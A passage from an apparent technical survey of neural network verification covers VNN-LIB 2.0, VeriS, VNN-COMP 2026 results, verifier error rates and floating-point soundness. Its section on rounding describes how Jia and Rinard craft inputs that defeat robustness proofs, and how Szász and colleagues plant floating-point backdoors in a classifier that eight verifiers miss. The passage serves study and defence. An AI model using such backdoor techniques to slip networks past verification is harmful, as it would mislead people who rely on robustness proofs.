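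Athavale and colleagues adapted the method to global robustness, which involves one network and two different inputs. They first had to define the property. The obvious definition, that any two inputs within $\varepsilon$ of each other get the same label, fails for every classifier that uses more than one label on a connected set of inputs, because inputs on opposite sides of a boundary between labels can be arbitrarily close together.

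An earlier definition therefore applies only to inputs that the network labels with high confidence, with the winning label's probability above a threshold. Every nearby input must get the same label, however low the network's confidence in it. Athavale and colleagues found this too strict, and require the labels to match only when the network is confident about both inputs. This weaker requirement is reasonable if a person reviews the low-confidence cases, but much less reassuring if nobody does.

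The previous method for global robustness handled networks of up to 15 ReLU neurons. TwoSafe, the new tool, handles networks with 500 ReLUs or six layers of 50, and up to 561 inputs. Its test cases include a network that classifies particles at CERN and one that recognises human activities from wearable sensors. Some of the improvement may come from the weaker definition rather than the better bounds. But local verifiers handle thousands of neurons, so the second run still adds a lot of computation.

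### Stating the question in a shared format

Verifiers normally receive the network in the ONNX format and the specification in VNN-LIB. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB assumed a single network with one input and one output, so anyone with a relational property had to merge the copies of the network into one ONNX file beforehand. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that a verifier given the merged file can't share bounds between the copies, and that the merged file isn't the one people deploy.

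Other properties required similar changes to the network. One competition set involved comparing a controller's output with a linear function of its input, so its designers added connections that carried the input through to the output. Another team built sines and cosines into its network because the specification language did not support them.

VNN-LIB 2.0 lets a specification declare several networks, or several uses of one network, and relate their inputs and outputs. It also gives access to hidden layers. For the example above, a search for a violation of monotonicity looks like this:

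```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output V float32 [1,1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0,0] 0.0) (<= U[0,0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,1] 0.0) (<= X[0,1] 1.0)))
(assert (<= X[0,0] U[0,0]))
(assert (== X[0,1] U[0,1]))
(assert (> Y[0,0] V[0,0]))
```

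The last line describes the violation, in which the output is higher for the lower input. The `equal-to` line means that both declarations refer to the same model file. The alternative, `isomorphic-to`, is for two networks with the same graph but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining or quantisation (storing the weights with fewer digits). Roy and colleagues expect this information to make verification much more efficient, because a verifier can apply what it deduces about one network to the other.

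Two new sets of aircraft instances in the 2026 competition exist only in version 2.0. One tests monotonicity, and the other compares networks of the same design. Each set has 50 instances, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds. Ladner and colleagues published the results before they had the designers' descriptions of either set, so their report doesn't give the inputs tested for monotonicity or the tolerance for the comparisons.

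All 50 monotonicity properties are false. Four verifiers found a counterexample to every one, and a fifth, CORA, found counterexamples to 47. The set therefore tests how well verifiers find violations, but not how well they prove monotonicity. The violations also don't show that the aircraft networks are faulty, because a good advisory need not be monotone in, for example, the intruder's direction. Without the specifications, it is hard to judge whether any of the 50 violations matters.

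The isomorphic set is more informative because most of its properties hold. The table compares it with the 186 original aircraft instances, which concern single runs.

| Verifier | Isomorphic: proved | Isomorphic: violated | Isomorphic: open | Original instances settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 46 | 4 | 0 | 186 of 186 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 0 | 10 | 186 of 186 |
| Vibecheck | 34 | 4 | 12 | 186 of 186 |
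| CORA | 28 | 4 | 18 | 184 of 186 |

Three of the four tools did much worse when they compared two networks. The second network is the most likely explanation, though differences in regions and conditions between the sets may also have contributed. PyRAT, which has zonotopes designed for relations between networks, produced the second most proofs but found none of the violations.

The competition includes monotone networks. One set of networks for computer systems includes some that estimate how many results a database query will return. Some of the set's specifications require a larger input to produce a larger output, and others bound the prediction error. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 instances in the set.

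### Input changes that go together

The same method of building part of the question into the network also works for a single run when the input region has an awkward shape. Local robustness usually lets every pixel or audio sample vary independently, but real distortions rarely change them independently. A blur changes all the pixels by the same rule, and a change of playback speed shifts a whole recording.

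*Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (Duong, Le and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriS, a tool that handles such changes. The property it verifies is local, because it concerns distortions of one given input. VeriS puts a small subnetwork in front of the original network. The subnetwork takes a single input $z$, which sets the strength of the distortion, and outputs the distorted signal.

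For a filter, the subnetwork is one linear layer. If $x$ is the original signal and $P * x$ the fully filtered one, it computes

$$x + z(P * x - x), \qquad 0 \le z \le 1.$$

Both $x$ and $P * x$ are fixed, so only $z$ varies. In the paper's toy example, a filter turns the signal (1, 2, 3, 4) into (1, 2.5, 4, 3), and the subnetwork outputs $(1,\ 2 + 0.5z,\ 3 + z,\ 4 - z)$. The proof covers the straight line between the two signals, but not other filters or a filtered signal with a little added noise.

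Time-warping, which stretches some parts of a signal and compresses others, takes more work. Sample $i$ of the warped signal comes from position $i + zc_i$ in the original, where $c_i$ is a chosen offset. That position usually falls between two samples, so VeriS averages them, giving sample $j$ the weight

$$\max(0,\ 1 - |i + zc_i - j|).$$

Verifiers handle absolute values poorly, so VeriS rewrites $|u|$ as $\max(u, 0) + \max(-u, 0)$, which is the toy network from the first section. The resulting encoding has three ReLUs for every pair of positions. With 4,000 audio samples there are 16 million pairs, so a network of 41,000 neurons grows to 48 million neurons.

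Duong and colleagues tested VeriS on 5,508 instances covering spoken commands, heart recordings and images. They set time limits of 30 seconds for filters and 60 seconds for time-warping. The main results use the verifier NeuralSAT.

| Distortion | Instances | Proved | Violated | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters and blurs | 3,564 | 2,582 | 760 | 222 |
| Time-warping | 1,944 | 947 | 0 | 997 |

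The paper's headline figure, 78 percent "verified", counts violations as well as proofs. The share of instances proved robust is 64 percent.

The heart-recording networks were far more sensitive to filtering than the speech networks. With filters at up to full strength, VeriS found violations in 174 of 288 heart instances and 45 of 360 speech instances. It found none under time-warping, which Duong and colleagues take as a sign that warping preserves the information the networks use. But more than half of the time-warping instances timed out, including 341 of the 360 speech instances at the highest strength, so there may be violations that VeriS did not find.

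Having only one input, $z$, helps a great deal because a verifier can split its range instead of splitting neurons. On low-pass filters, α,β-CROWN settled 95 percent of instances when it split the input and 39 percent when it split neurons. Without the rewriting and a merging of linear layers, it settled none of the time-warping instances.

The obvious alternative is to draw a box around all the distorted signals and use ordinary local robustness. Duong and colleagues tried this on the filter and blur instances. The verifier reported violations in all but 18 of the 3,564 instances and proved none. The boxes contained many signals that no permitted filter could produce, and the counterexamples were among these.

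### From one region to the whole domain

A classifier may change its label any number of times between two regions where a verifier has proved it robust. The number of such regions needed to cover the whole domain grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as it does for a grid of tests. If each proof allows every input to change by 0.1 in either direction on a scale from 0 to 1, covering the domain takes $5^5 = 3{,}125$ regions for five inputs and about $10^{548}$ for the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit.

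The 98 percent verified accuracy of one digit classifier in the previous section therefore applies to the neighborhoods of particular test images. For new images of the same kind, it is a statistical estimate of how often a proof would succeed. The network's robustness around any new image remains unproved until someone runs the verifier on that image.

A structural property proved for the whole domain can give guarantees at inputs that nobody has tested, without further verification. Suppose a verifier has proved that no output changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance. Some architectures guarantee such a bound by design. If the correct label's score exceeds every other score by at least $m$ at some input, it stays highest at every distance below $m/(2L)$, because each score can rise or fall by at most $L$ per unit of distance. But $L$ must be large enough for the steepest part of the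 function, so the guaranteed distance may be very small even where the function is nearly flat.

Some properties are useless unless they hold everywhere. An example is the neural safety certificate, a network $B$ that marks the states from which a controlled machine will remain safe. Say that $B(s) \le 0$ means "safe". The certificate must satisfy two conditions for every state $s$ in a bounded state space:

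$$B(s) \le 0 \Rightarrow s \text{ meets the safety constraints}, \qquad B(s) \le 0 \Rightarrow B(s') \le 0,$$

where $s'$ is the state one time step later. If both hold, a machine that starts in a marked state is in a marked state at the next step, and at every step after that, provided it stays within the bounded space. A single exception breaks the chain, so proofs around sampled states would not be enough.

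The second condition compares two runs of $B$, but here the controller and the machine's dynamics determine the second input from the first. In the competition's cersyve set, the designers combined both runs of $B$, the controller and the dynamics into one network, so a verifier receives an ordinary instance whose input region is the entire state space. The proof then holds for the dynamics as encoded in that network.

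Three verifiers settled all 12 instances in the set, proving six and refuting six. The designers supply a pretrained and a fine-tuned version of each certificate, and the fine-tuned ones are presumably the six that were proved. SuperSimple, which never splits, found all six violations but proved none of the certificates correct. The states have two to six dimensions, so these instances are much closer in dimension to the aircraft networks than to image classifiers.

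## What verifiers can settle in 2026

VNN-COMP gives the broadest picture of what verifiers can do, because its organisers run all the tools on the same instances. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 3,618 instances, grouped into 30 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94 percent of the instances in the main track. Interpreting that figure requires knowing where the instances come from.

### The 2026 competition

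Developers, researchers and companies propose sets of instances, and the competing teams vote on them. A set goes into the regular track if at least half of the teams vote for it, and into the extended track if at least one does. In 2026 the regular track had 24 sets with 3,373 instances, and the extended track had six sets with 245.

Whoever proposes a set also chooses the time limit for each instance, but the limits in a set may not total more than six hours. Two sets went over, at 11.5 and 15 hours. The average limit in the regular track was 141 seconds. Each team picks one of three Amazon cloud machines that cost the same to rent. Ten tools ran on the machine with a 24-gigabyte GPU, and three ran on a machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU.

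The organisers scale the points in each set so that the best tool gets 100. A set of 12 instances therefore counts as much as a set of 1,080, and the highest possible score in the regular track is 2,400. The table gives the results that Ladner and colleagues report for five of the tools.

| Tool | Place | Score | Proved | Violated | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 (94%) |
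| Vibecheck | 2 | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 (92%) |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 (79%) |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 (78%) |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 (46%) |

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, one of the organisers, wrote SuperSimple partly to show which sets have become too easy. It uses the same bound-propagation library as α,β-CROWN but never splits an instance into cases. It also ran without a GPU. It settled 1,613 fewer instances than the winner, and proofs account for 1,438 of that difference. Splitting and cutting planes evidently matter far more for proofs than for finding counterexamples.

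Some results in the "proved" column of the full tables are not proofs. SobolBox, which came twelfth, reported 204 times that a property holds because its samples of the network's outputs gave no sign of a violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". Tools can also be wrong. Agate scored zero after a late bug spoiled its counterexamples.

The totals can't be compared with those from 2025, because the sets in the regular track have changed. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists only 16, and at least three sets have since moved up from the extended track. The rankings are a little more informative. α,β-CROWN won both years, while NeuralSAT fell from second to fourth. The two competition reports list the same version of NeuralSAT, so its fall probably reflects new rivals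 and new instances. Ladner and colleagues suggest that future competitions include sets designed to track progress from year to year.

### A verifier written in two months

Vibecheck, the runner-up, was new in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software that an AI writes from a person's instructions. It combines bound propagation with optimised slopes, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and a branch-and-bound solver for GPUs. These methods are established, except perhaps the solver, which Wehbe and Bak describe as "maybe new".

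The α,β-CROWN team began work on the verifier in 2020, according to the University of Illinois ECE article *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, and has won the competition every year since 2021. Vibecheck settled only 56 fewer instances than α,β-CROWN, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. Bak's older verifier, nnenum, which predates coding agents, came eleventh with 1,378 instances, although it ran without a GPU and entered only about half of the sets.

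This is good evidence that turning published methods into a competitive verifier now takes much less work than it did. It is weaker evidence about what a newcomer could do. Bak has built verifiers for years and is one of the competition's organisers, so he knew which methods to ask for and what a wrong answer looks like. The sets from earlier years were public, which presumably gave the agent many problems to test its code on. α,β-CROWN and much of the other software in the field are also open source.

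In the extended track, Vibecheck scored 574 out of 600. Of the 26 points it lost, 24 were on the set that compares pairs of aircraft networks. Fewer verifiers had handled that kind of question before, which may be why an agent working from existing methods did worse on it.

### How the instances are chosen

Almost a third of the regular instances, 1,080 of 3,373, come from one set, safeNLP. Its networks decide whether a sentence belongs to a given class, such as users asking whether they are talking to a robot. The networks are tiny, with 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 neurons, because a separate language model first turns the sentence into numbers, and the verifier doesn't analyze that model. Even if the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled all 1,080 of these instances, it must have settled about 91 percent of the rest, so its overall share doesn't depend on this set.

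A more serious problem is that designers adjust the instances to suit the tools. Some adjustments make a set harder. The α,β-CROWN team removed images that plain CROWN could already prove robust from three image sets with 600 instances in all. (This also makes SuperSimple look worse than it would on unfiltered images, since CROWN is one of its two methods of proof.) Others make a set easier:

- The designers of a set about computer systems replaced a tree of small networks with one larger network, because verifiers can't easily handle the step that chooses between branches.
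- The object-detection network is a version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network in place of its main part.
- A set about the stability of a drone replaces the equations of flight with a small ReLU network that approximates them, so that verifiers don't have to deal with sines and cosines.

The regions can also be extremely small. In a set about indoor robots, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by angles such as 0.00025 degrees. A proof for movements that small covers little of the motion of a robot that drives around a room.

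Time limits influence which benchmarks people propose. A designer can fit 200 instances of 100 seconds each into six hours, or six instances of an hour each. Most choose many short instances, so the competition gives little information about what a verifier could do with a day or a week. Instances in the CORA set get only about 30 seconds each, because its designers consider a verification time of several days hard to justify in practice.

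Developers have a large say in which benchmark sets are used. The α,β-CROWN team proposed, alone or with others, seven of the 24 regular sets, which contain 1,006 instances. Other teams also had to vote for the sets, so this is no sign of unfairness, but people naturally propose problems they believe a verifier could solve. Voting also favors such problems. Four of the six sets in the extended track exist only in the new version of the specification language, and only six tools scored any points in that track.

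Developers also see the sets in advance and can tune their tools to them. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, tested older verifiers with their default settings, as an ordinary user would, on 79 image classifiers from the research literature with 100 images each. The tests took about one year of GPU time and 16 years of CPU time. Of the 5,000 instances with plain ReLU networks, 93 percent were settled by at least one of three GPU verifiers, but only 40 percent by all three, so a user who ran just one could have missed many answers that another would have given. König also found that pairs of tools with similar totals in the 2022 competition had settled quite different instances.

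### Wide and narrow networks

Kaulen also contributed a deliberately hard set to the competition. It draws on the six certified-training networks described earlier and includes, for each network, three of the 2,994 properties on which α,β-CROWN timed out. The time limit in the competition set averages 360 seconds, compared with 1,000 seconds in the original runs, where all 2,994 timeouts together took about 35 days of computing.

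The six networks form three pairs, and the two networks in each pair differ only in the width of their layers. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The last column adds the images that timed out to those proved robust, which gives an upper bound on the share of images on which the network is robust.

| Images and disturbance | Width | Proved robust | Timed out | Robust at most |
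|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 27.8% | 2.4% | 30.2% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 28.4% | 4.0% | 32.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 35.5% | 1.3% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 34.6% | 1.3% | 35.9% |

Extra width more than doubled the number of timeouts in the first pair and increased it by 70 percent in the second, as one would expect, since a wider layer has more neurons that can be unstable. In the third pair, trained for the largest disturbance, width made no difference.

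Because of the timeouts, it is unclear which network in the first pair is more robust. The standard network could be robust on 66.0 to 72.6 percent of the images and the wide one on 60.3 to 74.6 percent, so the wide network may well be better, even though its proved robustness is nearly six points lower. The ranges overlap in the other pairs as well. Kaulen concludes that verification is becoming a bottleneck for research on robust training, because better networks are of limited use if nobody can prove their guarantees.

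### Size and architecture

The competition's sets show why the number of parameters (weights and biases) can be a misleading measure of how large a network verifiers can handle, although it is the measure usually given.

| Set | Type of network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | fully connected | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds |
| Aircraft (ACAS Xu) | fully connected | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds |
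| Vision transformers | attention | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | convolutional | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| Two-level lattices | fully connected | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 10 minutes |
| Image generators | convolutional or attention | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 17 minutes |
| VGG-16 | convolutional | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 20 minutes |

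Several of the largest networks have only a few inputs, so a verifier can split the input region instead of the neurons. The lattice networks are also less complicated than their size suggests, because most of their weights are zero.

The vision transformers are by far the smallest image networks in the table, yet they are among the hardest to analyse. Their attention layers compute weighted averages whose weights depend on the input. A verifier must therefore bound products of two varying quantities, as well as the exponentials that produce the weights, and the triangle relaxation for ReLUs covers neither. The designers kept the networks to two or three layers with three attention heads each. They also replaced layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation divides by the spread of the values it receives, which changes with every input,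 whereas batch normalisation uses fixed numbers after training, so a verifier can treat it as a linear step.

The resulting networks label only about 60 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, with a permitted disturbance of 1/255. The standard convolutional network in the previous table labels 84 percent correctly, with a permitted disturbance of 2/255. Language models use the same kind of attention and have billions of parameters.

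Individual operations can also affect how many instances verifiers settle. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an image, is common in older image classifiers. In König's tests, at least one GPU verifier settled 38 percent of the instances whose networks combine ReLUs with max pooling, compared with 93 percent for plain ReLU networks. The networks also differed in other ways, so pooling may not explain the whole gap.

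VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, has both max pooling and by far the most parameters. Its 18 instances range from a change to a single pixel value to a change in all 150,528 of them. The number of varying inputs is a bigger obstacle than the weights, which take up only about half a gigabyte. A zonotope starts with one direction for each varying input, and the first layer of VGG-16 has 3.2 million neurons. Storing a full table of directions for that layer takes about 13 megabytes if one value varies and 1.9 terabytes if all of them do, which is about 80 times the memory of the competition's largest GPU.

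Verifiers can save some of that memory because each neuron in the first layer depends on only 27 pixel values. The saving shrinks in deeper layers, where neurons depend on larger parts of the image. A small change to one or a few pixels also leaves most neurons stable, so a proof is most realistic in these cases. When the whole image varies, a verifier can still search for counterexamples, since that only requires running the network and computing gradients.

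### Verifying a network in parts

Bound propagation reaches its memory limit sooner in networks with very wide layers. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* gives the example of a layer with 262,144 neurons and 4,096 inputs. Its weights alone take about 4 gigabytes, and the verifier needs more memory for the linear bounds and their slopes. One remedy is to split these matrices across several GPUs, as developers do when they train large models.

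Another is to verify the network piece by piece. Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, present CoVeNN, which works on top of an existing verifier. Suppose one cuts a network $f$ into a first part $f_1$ and a second part $f_2$, and chooses a set $A$ of possible values at the cut. The property then follows from two smaller proofs:

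$$\text{for every } x \in X, \; f_1(x) \in A, \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{for every } z \in A, \; P(f_2(z)) \text{ holds.}$$

The verifier needs to hold only one part in memory at a time, but $A$ is hard to choose. The first statement is false if $A$ is too small, and the second may fail if $A$ is so large that it includes values the first part never produces. In the two-neuron network used earlier, if we cut after the hidden layer and use a box for $A$, both neurons can reach 2 at once, which brings back the useless bound of 4. CoVeNN therefore refines $A$ repeatedly until the parts are accurate enough.

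On 140 properties of seven networks, CoVeNN verified nearly seven times as many as the best existing verifiers, which therefore verified no more than about 20. The result shows that splitting a network into parts can get past the memory limit on problems that other tools handle badly. It isn't evidence of a sevenfold gain on the competition's instances, because the leading tools already settle most of them.

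When even this takes too much computation, some developers settle for a statistical guarantee instead of a proof. Tumlin and colleagues added a mode to NNV that runs the network on sampled inputs and uses conformal inference, a statistical method, to estimate a range that should contain the outputs with a chosen probability. The computing time depends on how long the network takes to run, not on its design, so the method can handle large networks that outline regions in lung X-rays, which exact analysis cannot. But the guarantee applies only to inputs drawn at random in the same way as the samples, and the method can still miss a rare failure like the one in the $|x|$ network.

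## Whether the proof covers the network that runs

A verifier proves a statement about a mathematical function, but the thing that steers an aircraft or labels an image is a program. The proof applies to the program only if the program computes that function, and there are three separate places where this can go wrong:

- **Rounding.** The proof concerns real numbers, while the program uses floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits.
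- **Export.** The verifier reads an ONNX file, and the deployed program may compute something slightly different from what the file describes.
- **Verifier errors.** A method can be sound on paper while the code that implements it has bugs or rounding errors of its own.

A flawless verifier would remove only the last of these.

### How the order of additions changes an output

Most networks run in single precision, which can store every whole number up to $2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216$ but rounds 16,777,217 down to 16,777,216. Suppose a neuron adds 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216. If the program adds them from left to right, the 1 is lost to rounding in the first addition and the sum is 0. If it adds the two large numbers first, they cancel and the sum is 1. Double precision gives 1 in either order, but the same error occurs at $2^{53}$.

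The processor, the software library and the batch size (how many inputs the program handles at once) determine the order of additions. The weights don't, because the order makes no difference in exact arithmetic. A GPU adds parts of a sum in parallel, so the order can change even between two runs on the same machine.

### Images and networks that defeat a proof

In a trained network these differences are usually tiny, so they matter only when a property holds by a tiny margin. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how to find such cases on purpose. They took images on which the mixed-integer verifier MIPVerify had proved a network robust, and attacked each one in three steps:

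1. They darkened the image until the proof only just succeeded. Darkening it by less than another ten-millionth would have lost the proof.
2. They used the verifier to find the permitted variation of that image on which the correct label had the smallest lead.
3. They made random changes of at most two ten-millionths per pixel and kept those that reduced the lead in the real program, until the label flipped or the attempts ran out.

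The attack was tested on 64 images, half of them handwritten digits and half CIFAR-10 photographs, against five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. It succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Against Winograd convolution, a faster method with larger rounding errors, it succeeded on 32 of the 64 images. Against each of the other four methods, it succeeded on between 8 and 18.

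These images were chosen to be on the edge of robustness, so the 82 successes don't show how often ordinary proofs fail. The looser verifier CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits and for none of the darkened ones, so its imprecision worked as a safety margin. But this margin gives no protection if the attacker also designs the network. Jia and Rinard built a network whose label depends on whether one neuron's output exceeds $10^{-7}$. In exact arithmetic that output is always zero, and CROWN proved the network robust. In all five implementations, rounding errors pushed the output over the threshold.

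Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, took this much further. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed program could produce. They proved that a verifier can be the first without being the second, and a neuron that adds four numbers is enough to see why:

$$1 + 1 + 2^{24} - 2^{24}.$$

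An interval verifier that rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up can still give bounds that exclude the program's output. Adding from left to right, it needs no rounding here and gets exactly 2, the correct real-number answer. A program that starts with $2^{24}$ rounds away both ones and outputs 0.

Szász and colleagues built neurons like this into a digit classifier as backdoors. When the sum comes out one way, the network labels 98.11 percent of test images correctly. When it comes out the other way, the network switches to wrong labels and its accuracy falls to 0.11 percent. The table shows one of these networks, with the same weights throughout. (Flux is a machine-learning library for the language Julia.)

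| Batch size | PyTorch, CPU | PyTorch, GPU | Flux, CPU | Flux, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| 10 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% |

On a GPU, this network would show no errors when tested in batches of ten, but it would mislabel almost every image when run on one image at a time.

All eight verifiers in the study detected this backdoor, because its default order of additions happens to give wide intervals, but all eight missed two others. One is triggered by a change between single and double precision, and it worked as intended when Szász and colleagues ran the network. The other needs an unusual order of additions that did not occur in any of the eight environments they tried, so that failure is theoretical for now.

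An attack like this needs somebody who builds the network in bad faith and has a good idea of where it will run. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a weight of 16 million next to its exact negative. Checking for huge weights is a weak defence because, as Jia and Rinard point out, an attacker can spread an extreme factor over several layers. The risk is greatest for anyone who accepts networks from strangers because of a robustness proof.

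### Proofs that allow for rounding

If the deployed program always adds numbers in one known order, a verifier can use the same order, precision and rounding rules. Szász and colleagues show that interval arithmetic is then practically sound. If the order can vary, the verifier would have to find the worst order, a problem they suspect is NP-hard, which would mean that no fast general method is likely to exist.

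A verifier doesn't need the exact worst case, however. A textbook bound covers every order at once. If a program adds $n$ numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ in single precision, the result differs from the true sum by at most about

$$(n-1) \cdot 2^{-24} \cdot \left(|x_1| + \dots + |x_n|\right).$$

For the four-number sum above, this is about 6, so the bounds become −4 to 8 and include the 0 that the interval verifier missed. For a more typical neuron, with a thousand terms whose absolute values add up to 10, it is about 0.0006. Widening the bounds by that much at every neuron would add slack that grows from layer to layer. The formula also applies only if the program computes plain sums, which Winograd convolution doesn't.

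If the total rounding error of each score is proved to be at most $E$, and the verifier proves that the correct label leads by more than $2E$, then the deployed program also outputs that label. A guessed margin gives no such guarantee. Jia and Rinard reject the idea of verifying a radius of 0.1 and then claiming only 0.09999, because nobody has shown that the difference is large enough to cover the rounding error.

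Another solution is to use a network whose rounding errors can be undone. Suppose every weight and every neuron's output is a multiple of 0.5. Their products and sums are then multiples of 0.25, and if the program's error is always below 0.125, rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.25 recovers the exact answer. This is quantisation with steps chosen to be larger than the rounding error. The network must be trained for such coarse steps, and Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that far less research had gone into training and verifying these networks.

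### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to check. In 2025 the organisers of VNN-COMP found some that violated a property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues report that they had not seen this in earlier years. They scored the competition twice, once exactly and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth. The table gives the number of wrong answers in the regular track under each rule.

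| Tool | No tolerance | Tolerance of $10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

A more lenient rule for accepting counterexamples produces more errors, because each extra counterexample the organisers accept contradicts any tool that reported the property as proved. The totals confirm this, since each tool lost exactly as many proofs as it gained errors. Excluding SobolBox, whose "proved" answers come from sampling, a tolerance of one millionth changed 51 answers from right to wrong. Some of these may be valid proofs of properties that hold by less than that margin.

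Ladner and colleagues describe the rule that replaced this in 2026. The input of a counterexample must now satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on that input on a CPU, using a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running ONNX files. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and counts against any tool that claimed a proof. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than $10^{-4}$, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but no other tool loses any.

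Suppose the property is $y \le 2.5$, and one tool submits an input for which it computed 2.50001, while the reference run gives 2.49999. Both that tool and a rival that reported the property as proved get points, although their answers contradict each other. This seems a fair compromise for a competition, but it doesn't settle which answer is right for a network that will run on other hardware. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no fixed reference program can settle that.

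### How often verifiers are wrong

Under the new rule, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer in the regular track in 2026. Agate had 955, largely because of the late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each. The counts include both false proofs and invalid or missing counterexamples, but the counterexample errors are much less dangerous because they are easy to detect. The sentence classifiers of safeNLP account for 86 of NeuralSAT's 94 errors and 54 of nnenum's 58, which suggests a few recurring faults rather than many independent ones.

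The errors that the organisers can't count are more worrying. If a tool falsely reports a hard property as proved and no other tool finds a counterexample, the false proof earns full points. The results for the vision transformers don't reveal whether this happened. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales that came tenth overall, reported all 200 of their properties as proved, while the winner proved 123. On the CIFAR-100 classifiers, ACT settled only 49 of 200 instances and the winner settled 160. ACT may have a better method for transformers. But the benchmark's designers had already removed the images on which a strong attack succeeded, and they warn that the set may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers.

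SoundnessBench, from the α,β-CROWN team, is meant to fill this gap. It is the benchmark from the first section with hard-to-find planted counterexamples, and its 60 instances concern two small image networks. The designers know where they planted each counterexample, so a tool that reports a property with a planted counterexample as proved is certainly wrong, even if no competing tool can refute it. The results follow.

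| Tool | Proved | Violated | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |

Five tools proved 14 properties each, so probably those 14 hold and the other 46 have hidden counterexamples. CORA found none of the counterexamples but still passed, because it returned "unknown" instead of reporting a proof. Passing is reassuring but limited evidence, since the test covers two networks built from standard layers and would not reveal a bug in how a tool handles attention, for example.

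Another set in the competition, SAT ReLU, has known answers because it was built from logical formulas. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 50 formulas that have a solution and 50 that have none, and turned each into a small network with a property that fails exactly when the formula has a solution. All 14 of SuperSimple's errors and CORA's only error were on this set.

Developers can also test the bounds a verifier computes. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the results lie within its bounds. A single value outside them reveals a bug, but passing this check doesn't prove that the verifier is correct.

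Some errors come from the verifier's own rounding. Szász and colleagues repeated a 2021 attack by Zombori and others, which uses a network designed to trigger numerical errors in the optimisers that some verifiers rely on. Of the eight configurations that returned a result, three were wrong, and all three use such an optimiser. Configurations that used only bound propagation were unaffected. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness only when it runs on a CPU, but they entered it on the GPU machine in 2026.

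### Proofs that a simpler program can check

Nobody is likely to verify the whole of a modern verifier, which is a large program that runs on several platforms. The alternative is to have it write down a certificate for each proof, which a much smaller program can check. The certificate relies on a result about linear inequalities, Farkas' lemma. Consider

$$x + 2y \le 2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 3x + 6y \ge 9.$$

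Multiplying the first inequality by 3 gives $3x + 6y \le 6$. Combining this with the second inequality gives $9 \le 6$, so no $x$ and $y$ satisfy both. The multipliers, 3 and 1, are the certificate. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a finite set of linear inequalities has no solution. Checking them takes only multiplication and addition, even though finding them can take a long computation.

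A verifier can split a nonlinear ReLU network into enough cases that it is linear in each. The certificate is therefore a tree, with the whole question at the root. Each branching records a split, and each end point, or leaf, has its own multipliers.

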